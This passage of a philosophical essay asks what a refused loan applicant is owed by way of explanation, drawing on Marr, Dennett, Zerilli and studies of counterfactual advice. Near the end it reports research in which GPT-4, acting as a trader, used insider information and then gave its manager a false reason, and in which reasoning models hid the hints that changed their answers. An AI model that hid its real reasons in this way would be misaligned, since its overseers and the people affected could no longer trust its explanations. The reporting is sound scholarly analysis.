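Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, apply the idea to machine learning. They consider an algorithm that underestimates how likely patients from certain racial groups are to return to hospital. An explanation limited to the model might cite these patients' low healthcare costs over the previous year. But if the patients spent little because they couldn't afford treatment, low costs indicate unmet need rather than good health. Smart and Kasirzadeh want explanations to include such facts about society as well as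 facts about the model.

### True reasons and useless advice

The outcome reading already has a standard kind of answer. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Smart and Kasirzadeh give the example of telling a loan applicant that an income $5,000 higher would have led to approval. The bank can find such an explanation just by running altered applications through the model, without knowing anything about features or circuits.

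It does have to choose which change to mention. If it picks the smallest change to a single figure, it will tell Maya about her area, where a shift of about 0.173 would have been enough, compared with 0.325 for either credit history or income. But moving house to qualify for a loan is rarely sensible, and a credit history takes years to build. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a change the person could actually make.

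For some applicants, no single change is enough for approval. Tomas has an income of 0.2, a credit history of 0.2 and an area default rate of 0.5, which gives him a score of −0.15. Raising either his income or his credit history to the maximum would bring his score to 0.41, and moving to an area with no defaults would bring it to 0.30. If the bank's letter named only one of these factors, it would be true, but he could act on it and be refused again.

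Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied a closely related failure in explanations written by language models. The decisions came from seven sets of fixed rules, three covering American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlling access to computer systems. Because the rules were exact, Arunkumar could calculate which changes would reverse each refusal. The test set contained 420 refusals, half of which had more than one ground, and 20 language models wrote a total of 141,750 explanations. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, without changing what the person was asking for, could have reversed the decision.

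In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home suitable to live in. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B generated an explanation that correctly stated that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

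This problem was built into most of the rules. In six of the seven sets, 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more grounds had no single ground that an explanation could usefully cite alone. In the remaining set, the grounds shared a fact, so changing that fact could remove all of them.

Checking whether the cited ground was true did not reveal the problem. Arunkumar measured how well this check separated useful explanations from useless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller models, it scored 0.93 when a refusal had one ground and 0.49 when it had several.

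The strongest models passed on 92% to 99% of the refusals with several grounds, and the smallest on 23% to 70%. Even the strongest averaged only 84% on refusals with four or more grounds. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rate of 14 weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference to the three models Arunkumar tried it on. People who followed those models' suggestions exactly would have succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time.

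The results show that an explanation can be true and faithful to the decision and still fail to answer someone who asks "why me?" on the outcome reading. The remedy was fuller knowledge of how the system decides. When Arunkumar gave three of the models a complete list of the grounds, their average pass rate rose to 95%. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the results do not show how many real claimants have several grounds against them.

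Sometimes there is no useful advice to give. In 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several grounds, depending on the programme, facts the applicant could not change were enough on their own. Taylor argues that telling people this is still worthwhile, because they can then look elsewhere or vote for different rules.

### What people ask when they can ask anything

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people choose their own questions. They interviewed 24 people, each about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, which the Austrian employment agency never put into live use. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. The participants included job-seekers, retired people, job counsellors and care workers. Each could question a researcher for half an hour, and all but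 one then voted on whether to adopt the system.

Participants asked 187 questions about the system's specifications, 89 about how people would use it, 69 about its context and 43 about its data. Schmude and colleagues also sorted the questions by "explanatory stance", a scheme based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. Questions about data and specifications were often mechanical, which means they were about parts and processes. Questions about use and practical context tended to be about design and function. Questions about values were usually about the aims of the people behind the system, especially those of the employment agency.

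People who saw high risks in a system asked about the intentions behind it, and people who saw low risks asked how it worked. This suggests that the authority reading matters more as the stakes rise. But nearly everyone considered the wristband low-risk, and opinions about the employment algorithm varied widely, so the difference in questions may be due to the two systems as much as to risk.

The study also calls for caution because its participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, not responding to a refusal of their own. Only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case. The large number of technical questions is also misleading, because many came only in the second half of the session, after the researcher had handed out a list of sample questions collected from AI practitioners.

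Questions about which factors a system considers, and why, were an exception. There were 31, nearly all about the employment algorithm, and most came before the list. In one exchange, a job counsellor asked what the algorithm meant by "regional labor market". The researcher explained that it was supposed to reflect the number of available jobs but also stood in for where a person lived. "I find that quite discriminatory," the counsellor replied. A factual question about an input had led directly to an objection on the criterion reading, much the same as Maya's objection to the use of her area's default rate.

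## Marr's three levels applied to a refusal

*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a paper on explanation in cognitive science, lists Dennett's work alongside the neuroscientist David Marr's influential three levels. Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that nobody fully understands an information-processing machine until they understand it at all three levels. Zednik has since used the levels to argue that a refused applicant usually doesn't need to look inside the network.

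### What a cash register does, and why

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why that suits its task. The register adds prices, rather than multiplying them, because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them in one batch or two. Someone who returns an item for a refund should have paid nothing for it overall. According to Marr, these rules define addition, so addition is the right thing for the register to compute.

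The algorithmic level covers how the machine adds, including how it represents numbers. One register might use decimal digits, add from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine, while another might work in binary. The implementation level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors.

The levels are only loosely connected, and Marr thought a correct explanation has to be at the appropriate one. The physical machinery of sight largely explains the spot people see after staring at a light bulb. But some line drawings of a cube seem to flip between two orientations, and few people would accept an explanation of this that didn't mention that the drawing could depict two different shapes.

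### Maya's network at each level

| Level | Cash register | Maya's network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what | Adds prices | Turns income, credit history and area default rate into a score |
| Computational: why | Addition fits the rules shoppers expect of a bill | The score tracks how reliably similar borrowers repaid, which the bank wants to predict |
| Algorithmic: how | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Figures from 0 to 1, two sums with thresholds, then a weighted total |
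| Implementation: where | Wires and transistors, or a child with a pencil | The chips in the bank's computer, or Maya with a pencil |

Researchers disagree about where the weights belong. The table follows Marr, for whom the bottom level is hardware. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) instead put units and weights at the implementation level, as the counterpart of neurons in a brain, though they acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two lower levels. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly places much of interpretability research at the implementation level. On either view, the weights are below the computational level.

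A small change to the network shows how far the levels can come apart. Suppose the bank replaces h1 with two units, h1a and h1b. Each does the same sum as h1, but has half its weight in the score:

score = 0.3 + 0.4 h1a + 0.4 h1b − 1.5 h2

For Maya, each new unit has an activation of 0.3 and adds 0.12, so her score is still 0.24 and the bank still refuses her. Every other possible applicant also gets the same score as before.

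The mechanism has changed, though. Defining the network now takes sixteen numbers instead of eleven, and switching off a unit has a different effect. An applicant with an income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.5 and an area default rate of 0.1 scores 0.94. Switching off h1 in the old network drops the score to 0.30, and the bank refuses. Switching off h1a or h1b alone in the new network drops it only to 0.62, and the bank still lends. Someone who tested the units one at a time would call h1 essential, but might conclude that neither of its replacements mattered.

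The bank probably refused Maya for the same reason with the new network as with the old one. If so, the number of units is not part of the answer to her question.

Trained networks show the same pattern. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks that add numbers as if on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. Earlier analyses had disagreed about how such networks work. The paper reports that their circuits do differ, but that at a more abstract level they all use the same solution. (Researchers can sometimes also give several circuit explanations of a single network, which is a separate difficulty.)

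The lower levels matter more when something breaks. Suppose a fault disables h1a on the day Ana applies. Her score falls from 0.56 to 0.28 and the bank refuses her. The fault is the right answer to her "why me?", but studying what the network is supposed to compute would not reveal it. Pillow (2024) accuses Marr of favouring the computational level over the other two, and cases like Ana's support the complaint.

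### Zednik's case for looking out

Since opacity is relative to a person, Zednik asks what people in different roles need to know. Using the example of a system that assesses loan risk, Zednik matches each of six roles with one or more of Marr's questions.

| Role | In the loan example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A bank teller who enters the applicant's data | What? |
| Executor | An employee who uses the score to decide | Why? |
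| Decision subject | The applicant | Why? |
| Data subject | A past borrower whose records trained the system | Why? |
| Examiner | A regulator or auditor | Why? |
| Creator | An engineer who builds or repairs the system | How? Where? |

A teller needs to know what goes into the system and what comes out, for example whether a date of birth starts with the year. An engineer who wants to change the system's behaviour needs to know how it works, and occasionally which piece of hardware does what. Zednik says applicants want to know why the system does what it does.

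Zednik then adapts a definition of "why" from *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010), where Shagrir argues that what the brain computes suits a visual task because relations among its cells resemble relations in the surroundings. In the loan case, the network computes a function from input numbers to a risk score. Outside the network, a regularity connects people's actual incomes and addresses with whether they repay. Answering the why-question means showing that the function tracks this regularity.

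People who ask why should therefore study the environment in which the system learned or now operates. Zednik calls this "looking out", and contrasts it with "looking inside", which answers questions about how and where. On this view, complete mechanistic knowledge mostly wouldn't answer Maya's question, which is about borrowers and their debts.

Zednik illustrates the point with a well-known story, probably untrue, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks from a cloudy one. The network sorted the pictures correctly by responding to the weather. A commander about to open fire would need to know that, but would not need to know the network's weights.

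### Testing the argument on Maya

On the criterion reading, looking out answers part of Maya's question well. Her area's default rate counts because of how past borrowers from such areas repaid their loans, and that history is not part of the arithmetic of her score.

On the outcome reading, however, she is asking what the system does. She would have needed an income of 0.825, a figure that comes from the function alone, whether or not the function corresponds to anything real. Zednik assigns applicants the why-question partly because he reads the GDPR as possibly letting them learn which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system calculated it. The Court of Justice has since gone further in CK's case by requiring an explanation of the procedure as well.

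Applicants can also have good reason to ask how. Zednik imagines a loan system that has learned abstract categories roughly matching character traits, and that classifies someone as foolhardy because they were once the victim of a Ponzi scheme. Zednik treats this as a matter for engineers, but the applicant would surely want to know it too, and might well find it insulting. The category comes between the inputs and the score, so people have to look inside the system to find it.

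Looking outside the network for an explanation may even require looking inside it. One of Zednik's main tools for why-questions is the heatmap, which highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. In the tank story, a heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds. But the method Zednik describes for producing one works backwards through the network, layer by layer, using its weights and activations. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) takes a similar view of research on reading, in which psychologists use language models to estimate how unexpected each word is. It argues that they must understand what happens between a model's input and output before they can use the model even as a computational-level description.

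The most serious problem is that a function can suit its task and still be unfair. Zednik expects examiners to find out whether a risk score is legitimate or the system discriminates by associating a foreign birthplace with high risk. If people born abroad did default more often in the bank's old files, the network would be tracking a real regularity. The why-question would then have a satisfactory answer in Zednik's sense, but the system would still be discriminating. Maya's objection to the area default rate likewise stands even if the rate predicts default.

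### Purposes and constraints at the top level

A defender of Marr can reply that Zednik's "why" is too narrow. Marr explains why the cash register adds by citing rules about what people ought to pay, not a regularity in the environment. A customer charged for something she had returned would complain that the shop had broken one of those rules, and she wouldn't need to know how the register worked. Zednik notes that the register's customers correspond to decision subjects.

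Philosophers disagree about how much the computational level includes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe one reading on which it mainly specifies a mathematical function, and another on which it is about the problem the system solves. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel complain that philosophers have overlooked Marr's emphasis on both what a system computes and why.

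If the computational level includes purposes and constraints, it can include fairness. If the bank's task is to lend fairly as well as profitably, Maya's principle could be a constraint on the function, requiring that two applicants with the same income and credit history get the same score wherever they live. Her network breaks this rule. To comply, the bank would have to remove the effect of h2. If it changed nothing else, Maya would score 0.54 and get her loan. The constraint would give her an explanation at this level of why the network was wrong for the task, as well as how it scored her.

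This reply succeeds against the narrow reading, since Marr's own example relies on norms. But shoppers already accept the rules for a bill, whereas Maya and the bank disagree about the rules for a loan. The bank can say that its task is to predict repayment and that its function does this well. Marr's method can show whether a function satisfies given constraints, but somebody still has to argue for the constraints, which are most of what Maya and the bank disagree about.

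### From the bottom level to the top

Complete knowledge of the lower levels settles what a network computes, because the weights determine the output for every input. The worked table of Maya's score is an example of what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the "straightforward explanation", a trace of everything the network calculates for one input. Such a trace exists for every network and input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the network's output. The paper adds that the trace is not usually a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating.

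In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much they could learn from full access to a mechanism. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as if it were a brain and applied standard neuroscience methods while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

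"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a simulated microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Only one game needed each of a further 186, so a careless researcher might have concluded that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor actually helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that isn't specific to any game. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

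Other methods did detect real structure, including the chip's clock signal. But none led to the account engineering students learn, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and the processor uses adders to carry out instructions.

The study leaves open the possibility of working upwards from the transistors. Jonas and Kording blame the methods and say that better theories would have helped, since they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Complete mechanistic knowledge of a network includes its equivalent of the adders. The study is good evidence that assuming such knowledge is assuming a lot, because having all the data was not enough.

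The "why" is harder to recover from the lower levels. If a charity ran an exact copy of Maya's network and offered free debt advice to anyone who scored below 0.5, Maya's 0.24 would qualify her. She would have scored 0.54 without the area default rate, so the same input that lost her the loan would get her the advice. Every weight, activation and circuit would be the same in both organisations, so someone who knew only the network could not tell whether a low score meant a refusal or an offer of help, let alone whether the function was appropriate.

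Marr similarly claims that nobody can understand depth perception "simply by thinking about neurons". But complete mechanistic knowledge of the network does include some facts about the world outside it, because an engineer can't describe h2 correctly without knowing that it responds to default rates in an applicant's area. It leaves out the bank's purpose for the score and the evidence that the score serves that purpose.

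### Language models and problems without a short theory

Researchers can sometimes explain much of a language model's behavior at the computational level. Ku and colleagues take this level to be the model's training objective, which is mainly to predict the next word or part of a word. They describe tests in which GPT-4, now an old model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, probably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. The researchers could predict this kind of mistake from the training objective without examining the model's internals.

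But predicting text is not a lender's task. If a bank used a language model to assess applications, the training objective might explain some of the model's odd errors, but the bank would still have to show that the model's output suited lending. The objective also leaves a lot unexplained. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers know the hardware, the program and the training objective of these models, yet still fail to predict many of their abilities. Engineers don't know the procedure the model learned, and they have to look inside the model to find it.

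Behaviour alone is an uncertain guide to that procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) responds to critics who stress that a language model can match human behaviour without processing language as humans do. For the same reason, a bank could not assume that a model used the same grounds as its loan officers just because it had refused the same people so far. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends studying several levels together, so that findings at one level can narrow the possibilities at another.

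All this assumes that there is something fairly simple to find at the top level. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already warned that there may not be. A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what a system must compute, and why, separately from any particular algorithm. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, has one such theory but several algorithms for calculating it. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it simultaneously and their "interaction is its own simplest description".

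Marr suggested predicting how a protein folds as an example of a Type 2 problem. Many forces act on the chain, and at each moment only a few matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some of the forces, so it is likely to fail. Marr added that the two types are the ends of a spectrum.

Maya's original network is close to the Type 1 end, because anyone can state its rule in a sentence or two. A network that combined thousands of weak clues about each applicant, with a different handful deciding each case, might be close to the other end. Looking out would then reveal no short regularity to tell the applicant about, and looking inside would give a complete account too long to use. The engineer could still calculate what would have changed a particular decision, so the outcome reading would have an answer even if the criterion reading had no short one.

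Marr also thought nobody can be sure that a problem lacks a Type 1 theory, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The key decisions may be buried under the many small ones that any working program contains. So even if a bank calls its network too complicated to explain, there may be a simpler account that nobody has found yet. In the meantime, the bank could defend the network by its results. Marr proposed judging programs of this kind that way, since working well might be their only merit. That might satisfy a regulator who wanted to know whether the bank's predictions were accurate, but it would not tell Maya what had counted against her.

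## Dennett's three stances and the standard set for people

A loan officer's brain is probably closer to the Type 2 end of Marr's spectrum than any bank's neural network is, and Zerilli puts people and deep networks in the same class for that reason. Nobody has a short theory of how billions of neurons turn a loan file into a refusal. Applicants ask loan officers for reasons anyway, and usually get a sentence or two that they can argue with. If such an answer is good enough from an officer, a machine may not need to give more. The argument for treating officers and machines alike relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people explain and predict behaviour.

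### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can choose between three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to try it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

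A player who takes the design stance ignores the physics and asks what each part is for. Anyone who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions, if every part does its job. The parts can be as small as a transistor or as large as a routine that generates strategies.

From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent. The player assumes it has information (the rules and the position of the pieces) and goals (checkmate, winning pieces), then predicts that it will make the best move given that information and those goals. The prediction can fail if the program has a weakness. But Dennett thought this was the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of 1971, because even their designers could no longer predict them from the design stance.

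In that paper Dennett doesn't claim that the computer really has beliefs. Someone who prefers to talk about its "information-store" instead of its beliefs will predict the same move. Dennett later went further and argued that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense. The choice of stance remains a practical matter. One person might take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

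All three stances can be applied to Maya's network. A technician could trace currents through the bank's chips. An engineer could explain that h2 switches on when an area's default rate passes 0.2 and lowers the score. A loan officer might tell her that the system takes people from areas like hers to be bad risks. Features and circuits are parts with functions, so someone who explains a score by citing them is taking the design stance. The question is whether complete mechanistic knowledge would also let someone give the loan officer's kind of explanation.

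### A world with nothing hidden

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, considers the Game of Life, whose mechanism an observer can know completely. The game consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on (or stays on), and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every later state of the grid perfectly.

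Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider", made of five cells, travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it. Mathematicians have shown that such parts could in principle form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. By one estimate, a self-copying version would need about 10¹³ cells.

An observer who knew only the cells and the rule could predict everything this machine did without ever suspecting that it was playing chess, but would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. A second observer who guessed that it was playing chess could predict its likely next move in their head, though they might sometimes be wrong.

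Both sides of the dispute about mechanism can find support in this example. The chess game is already there in the cells, but the first observer knows all the facts about the cells and still misses it. Complete mechanistic knowledge of a network goes beyond what this observer knows, because it includes correct descriptions of the features and circuits, which are comparable to the gliders and eaters. An engineer could have those descriptions and still not recognise the network's equivalent of the chess game.

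Dennett counts a pattern as real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a picture of 900 dots shows black and white stripes, with a quarter of the dots wrong. One person might describe it as "stripes, with 25% noise", which is a good description for many purposes. Another might find a more complicated pattern with fewer exceptions. If they bet on the next dot, both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide that only one of the patterns is real.

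These gamblers can tolerate mistakes because they bet many times, but a refused applicant wants a single refusal explained. A description of the bank's system that is right about 95% of applicants may be wrong about her.

### Why stances are not levels

Dennett's stances resemble Marr's levels but serve a different purpose. In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook describe Marr's levels as a unifying method for studying the mind, in which each level answers a different question and researchers use the levels together. For instance, a proposal about which function a brain computes gains support from a plausible account of the steps that compute it.

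Dennett's stances are alternative strategies, so an observer who succeeds with one need not try the others. A chess player who can predict a computer's moves by attributing goals to it doesn't also have to take the design and physical stances. Marr's top level, by contrast, need not involve an agent. He explains why a cash register adds without attributing desires to it.

Marr and Dennett differ on what would count as a complete answer for Maya. Marr treats an explanation of what the system computes and why as one part of understanding it. For Dennett, "it took you to be a bad risk because of your area" could be all the explanation she needs, as long as it predicts the system's behavior well.

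### The case for a single standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use Dennett's account to argue against holding machines to a higher standard than people. Their first premise is that people justify their actions from the intentional stance, by citing what they believed and wanted. Mary might explain that she is staying in on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a home. She wouldn't describe her neurons, and her friends wouldn't want her to. Officials explain themselves in the same way, though they have to leave out some reasons that are fine in private life. For example, a dislike of Auckland is a good reason not to move there, but not a good basis for public policy.

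The second premise is that these explanations reveal little about how the decision was made. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one. The checker is unlikely to give grooming as the reason, and may not know that it was. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. According to The Psychologist, another research team similarly concluded that we "delude ourselves" about how well we understand human decision-makers. The team objected to stricter transparency rules for algorithms that are more accurate than people, but the magazine pointed out that somebody has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

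Zerilli's third premise is that the standards of a job should apply to whoever or whatever does it, unless there is a special reason to depart from them. A machine that decides on loans or parole does a job that a person used to do. Higher stakes can justify stricter standards, but Zerilli and colleagues think they do so for people and machines alike. An intentional explanation should therefore normally be enough from a machine as well. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords recommended that nobody deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues consider that a double standard, because no human official could meet it if it meant disclosing the inner workings.

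Zerilli's later paper adds a defence that doesn't depend on the comparison with people. A useful explanation has to be short enough to understand and name factors that actually influenced the decision, which people can test by using the explanation to predict other decisions. An explanation that cites beliefs and goals can meet both requirements. Zerilli suggests that scanning council members' brains would be a poor way to learn why they had banned tall buildings.

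Whether an explanation is short and predictive seems to matter more here than whether it is intentional. Zerilli and colleagues count an insurer's statement that less driving at night would have earned a driver a cheaper rate as an explanation at the intentional level. But the statement mentions no belief or goal, and an engineer could have written it from the design stance. Zerilli later accepts that an explanation need not mention beliefs if it is brief and predicts well. This makes the argument easier to defend, but a good summary of the mechanism might then qualify too.

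### Reading beliefs into a parole network

Zerilli's main example is a network from Turgut Ozkan's doctoral thesis that sorts offenders by whether they are likely to reoffend. It takes 80 facts about each person and passes them through three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer and there is a single output, the network has 1,364 weights.

Zerilli treats the 80 facts as beliefs about the prisoner, and whatever the network learned in training as general beliefs about reoffending. The network's goal is to assign a risk score. This goal is trivial, but an observer needs to know it to predict what the network will do. Similarly, you can't predict what someone will do next from their opinions about crime unless you also know that they sit on a parole board.

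Some of the general beliefs might look like this:

- If the offence is more serious than 8 out of 10 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Anyone can now predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose offence rates 7 will count as low risk. Real tools can be this simple in effect. One American risk tool used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from as few as two, age and number of previous convictions. The beliefs can also be enough for a legal challenge. Zerilli argues that if a system associated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage with crime, the prisoner could contest its score without seeing any weights.

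But the two beliefs conflict for a well-behaved 40-year-old whose offence rates 9, since the first implies a high risk and the second a low one. Zerilli acknowledges that such beliefs may hold only for some cases and may contradict others, and that finding them is the main difficulty. Here the prisoner needs to know which belief prevailed. Someone has to examine or test the network to find out, and complete mechanistic knowledge of it would provide the answer.

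Zerilli also allows several exceptions. An explanation is inadequate if it doesn't predict well. People can reasonably expect a fuller account of a very simple system, partly because what it does hardly amounts to making a decision. Maya's eleven-number network is surely simple enough, so by Zerilli's rule she could expect the whole formula.

Correlations that nobody can explain are another exception. One medical model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which made no sense until researchers realised that hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Before that, a doctor could have known what the model "believed" without knowing whether to act on it. Engineers also need to understand a system's design to repair malfunctions.

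### Two arguments for asking more of machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that malfunctions reveal a more general problem. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor gave the Boeing 737 Max's automatic stability system a false reading of the aircraft's angle. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description is accurate, but it omits the fact investigators most needed, that the design let a single sensor cause a disaster.

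People malfunction too, and when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a supposed wish to insult strangers. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore accept that explanations of design matter for humans as well. But engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm, whereas nobody can do the same with a colleague's brain. People are also more responsible for machines they design than for each other. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should by default make algorithms as transparent as we reasonably can, even if that is more than we could ask of a person.

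The crash barely weakens Zerilli's later position, because that position makes an exception for malfunctions. The argument about feasibility weakens it more. If somebody already has complete mechanistic knowledge of a network, explaining its design takes little extra work, so "no human could do this" is a weak excuse for withholding the explanation. The explanation may be more useful to an auditor than to Maya, but her complaint could depend on the auditor having it. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

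Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns networks to which the intentional stance may not apply. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures using a feature calculated by multiplying powers and roots of the brightness of several pixels. No ordinary belief corresponds to this feature. A simplified explanation might use such a belief anyway, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the feature, since nobody knows what the feature means.

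Dennett could reply that the hidden units are the wrong place to look for beliefs. The intentional stance requires only that ascribing beliefs to a system predicts its behaviour, and "it thinks there's a dog in the picture" may predict it very well. But this helps less when someone asks why the network missed a particular dog, because what misled it may be a combination of pixels that nobody can put into words. Complete mechanistic knowledge would not necessarily help either, since a correct description of that combination might just be its formula.

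### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often don't know why they decided something, but argues that giving a reason changes what they do next. In studies of "choice blindness", researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice and sincerely defended a choice they hadn't made. Zerilli's side can cite this as evidence that human reasons are unreliable. But Peters points out that participants who later chose between the same faces again tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar study about political views, the false opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

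Peters attributes this partly to social pressure. If a recruiter rejects a candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, colleagues will complain about the inconsistency. Most people therefore try to act on the reasons they have given, so those reasons become better guides to their behaviour over time.

A program that explains another program's decisions has no such effect. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate program that explains its predictions by age instead, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will often predict the system's result correctly, but it is wrong about the cause and will stay wrong until a person corrects it.

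This is an advantage of human decision-makers, though mostly for future applicants. A loan officer who invents a reason for refusing Maya and applies it consistently from then on becomes more predictable, but Maya still has a false explanation. Complete mechanistic knowledge would expose the error about ethnicity straight away. The deployer could also do some of the regulating itself by changing the system to match the reasons it gives applicants. Peters doesn't claim that people are more transparent overall, and in 2022 knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict decisions.

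### When the system writes its own reasons

Zerilli argues in part that supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". An observer can therefore assume good faith, which nobody can safely do with a parole officer who may have a secret connection to a prisoner. This assumption is reasonable for a network like Ozkan's, which only produces a score. But a language model can also write out reasons for its answer, and those reasons can be false.

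The reasons a model gives can even be false in a way that looks deliberate. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm. It received an insider tip and traded on it, although it acknowledged in its notes that management would disapprove. It then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. From the intentional stance, the obvious explanation is that GPT-4 wanted to hide what it had done. The manager would have been wrong to assume good faith, whether or not GPT-4 had a motive in any deeper sense.

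In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that write out their reasoning before answering leave out something that influenced the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

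Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasoning without planting any hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both, or no to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

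The same model looks almost perfectly faithful on one test and mostly unfaithful on the other. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all the pairs of questions they asked, while Chen and colleagues looked only at answers that a known influence had changed. The second figure is more useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know whether the stated reasons would mention her address if it had made the difference. All these models are well over a year old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from loan files, so the exact percentages may not apply to her case.

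These results undermine the assumption of good faith, but they don't refute the argument for a single standard. Zerilli asks only that a machine's explanations be as accurate as a person's, and the people in the choice-blindness studies also explained their choices poorly. Language models also complicate Peters's objection. When a model writes its reasons before its decision, those reasons become part of the input for the words that follow, so they can influence the decision, which a separate explanation program cannot do. The hint experiments show that influences the model doesn't mention can still affect the decision.

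### Looking for beliefs inside the network

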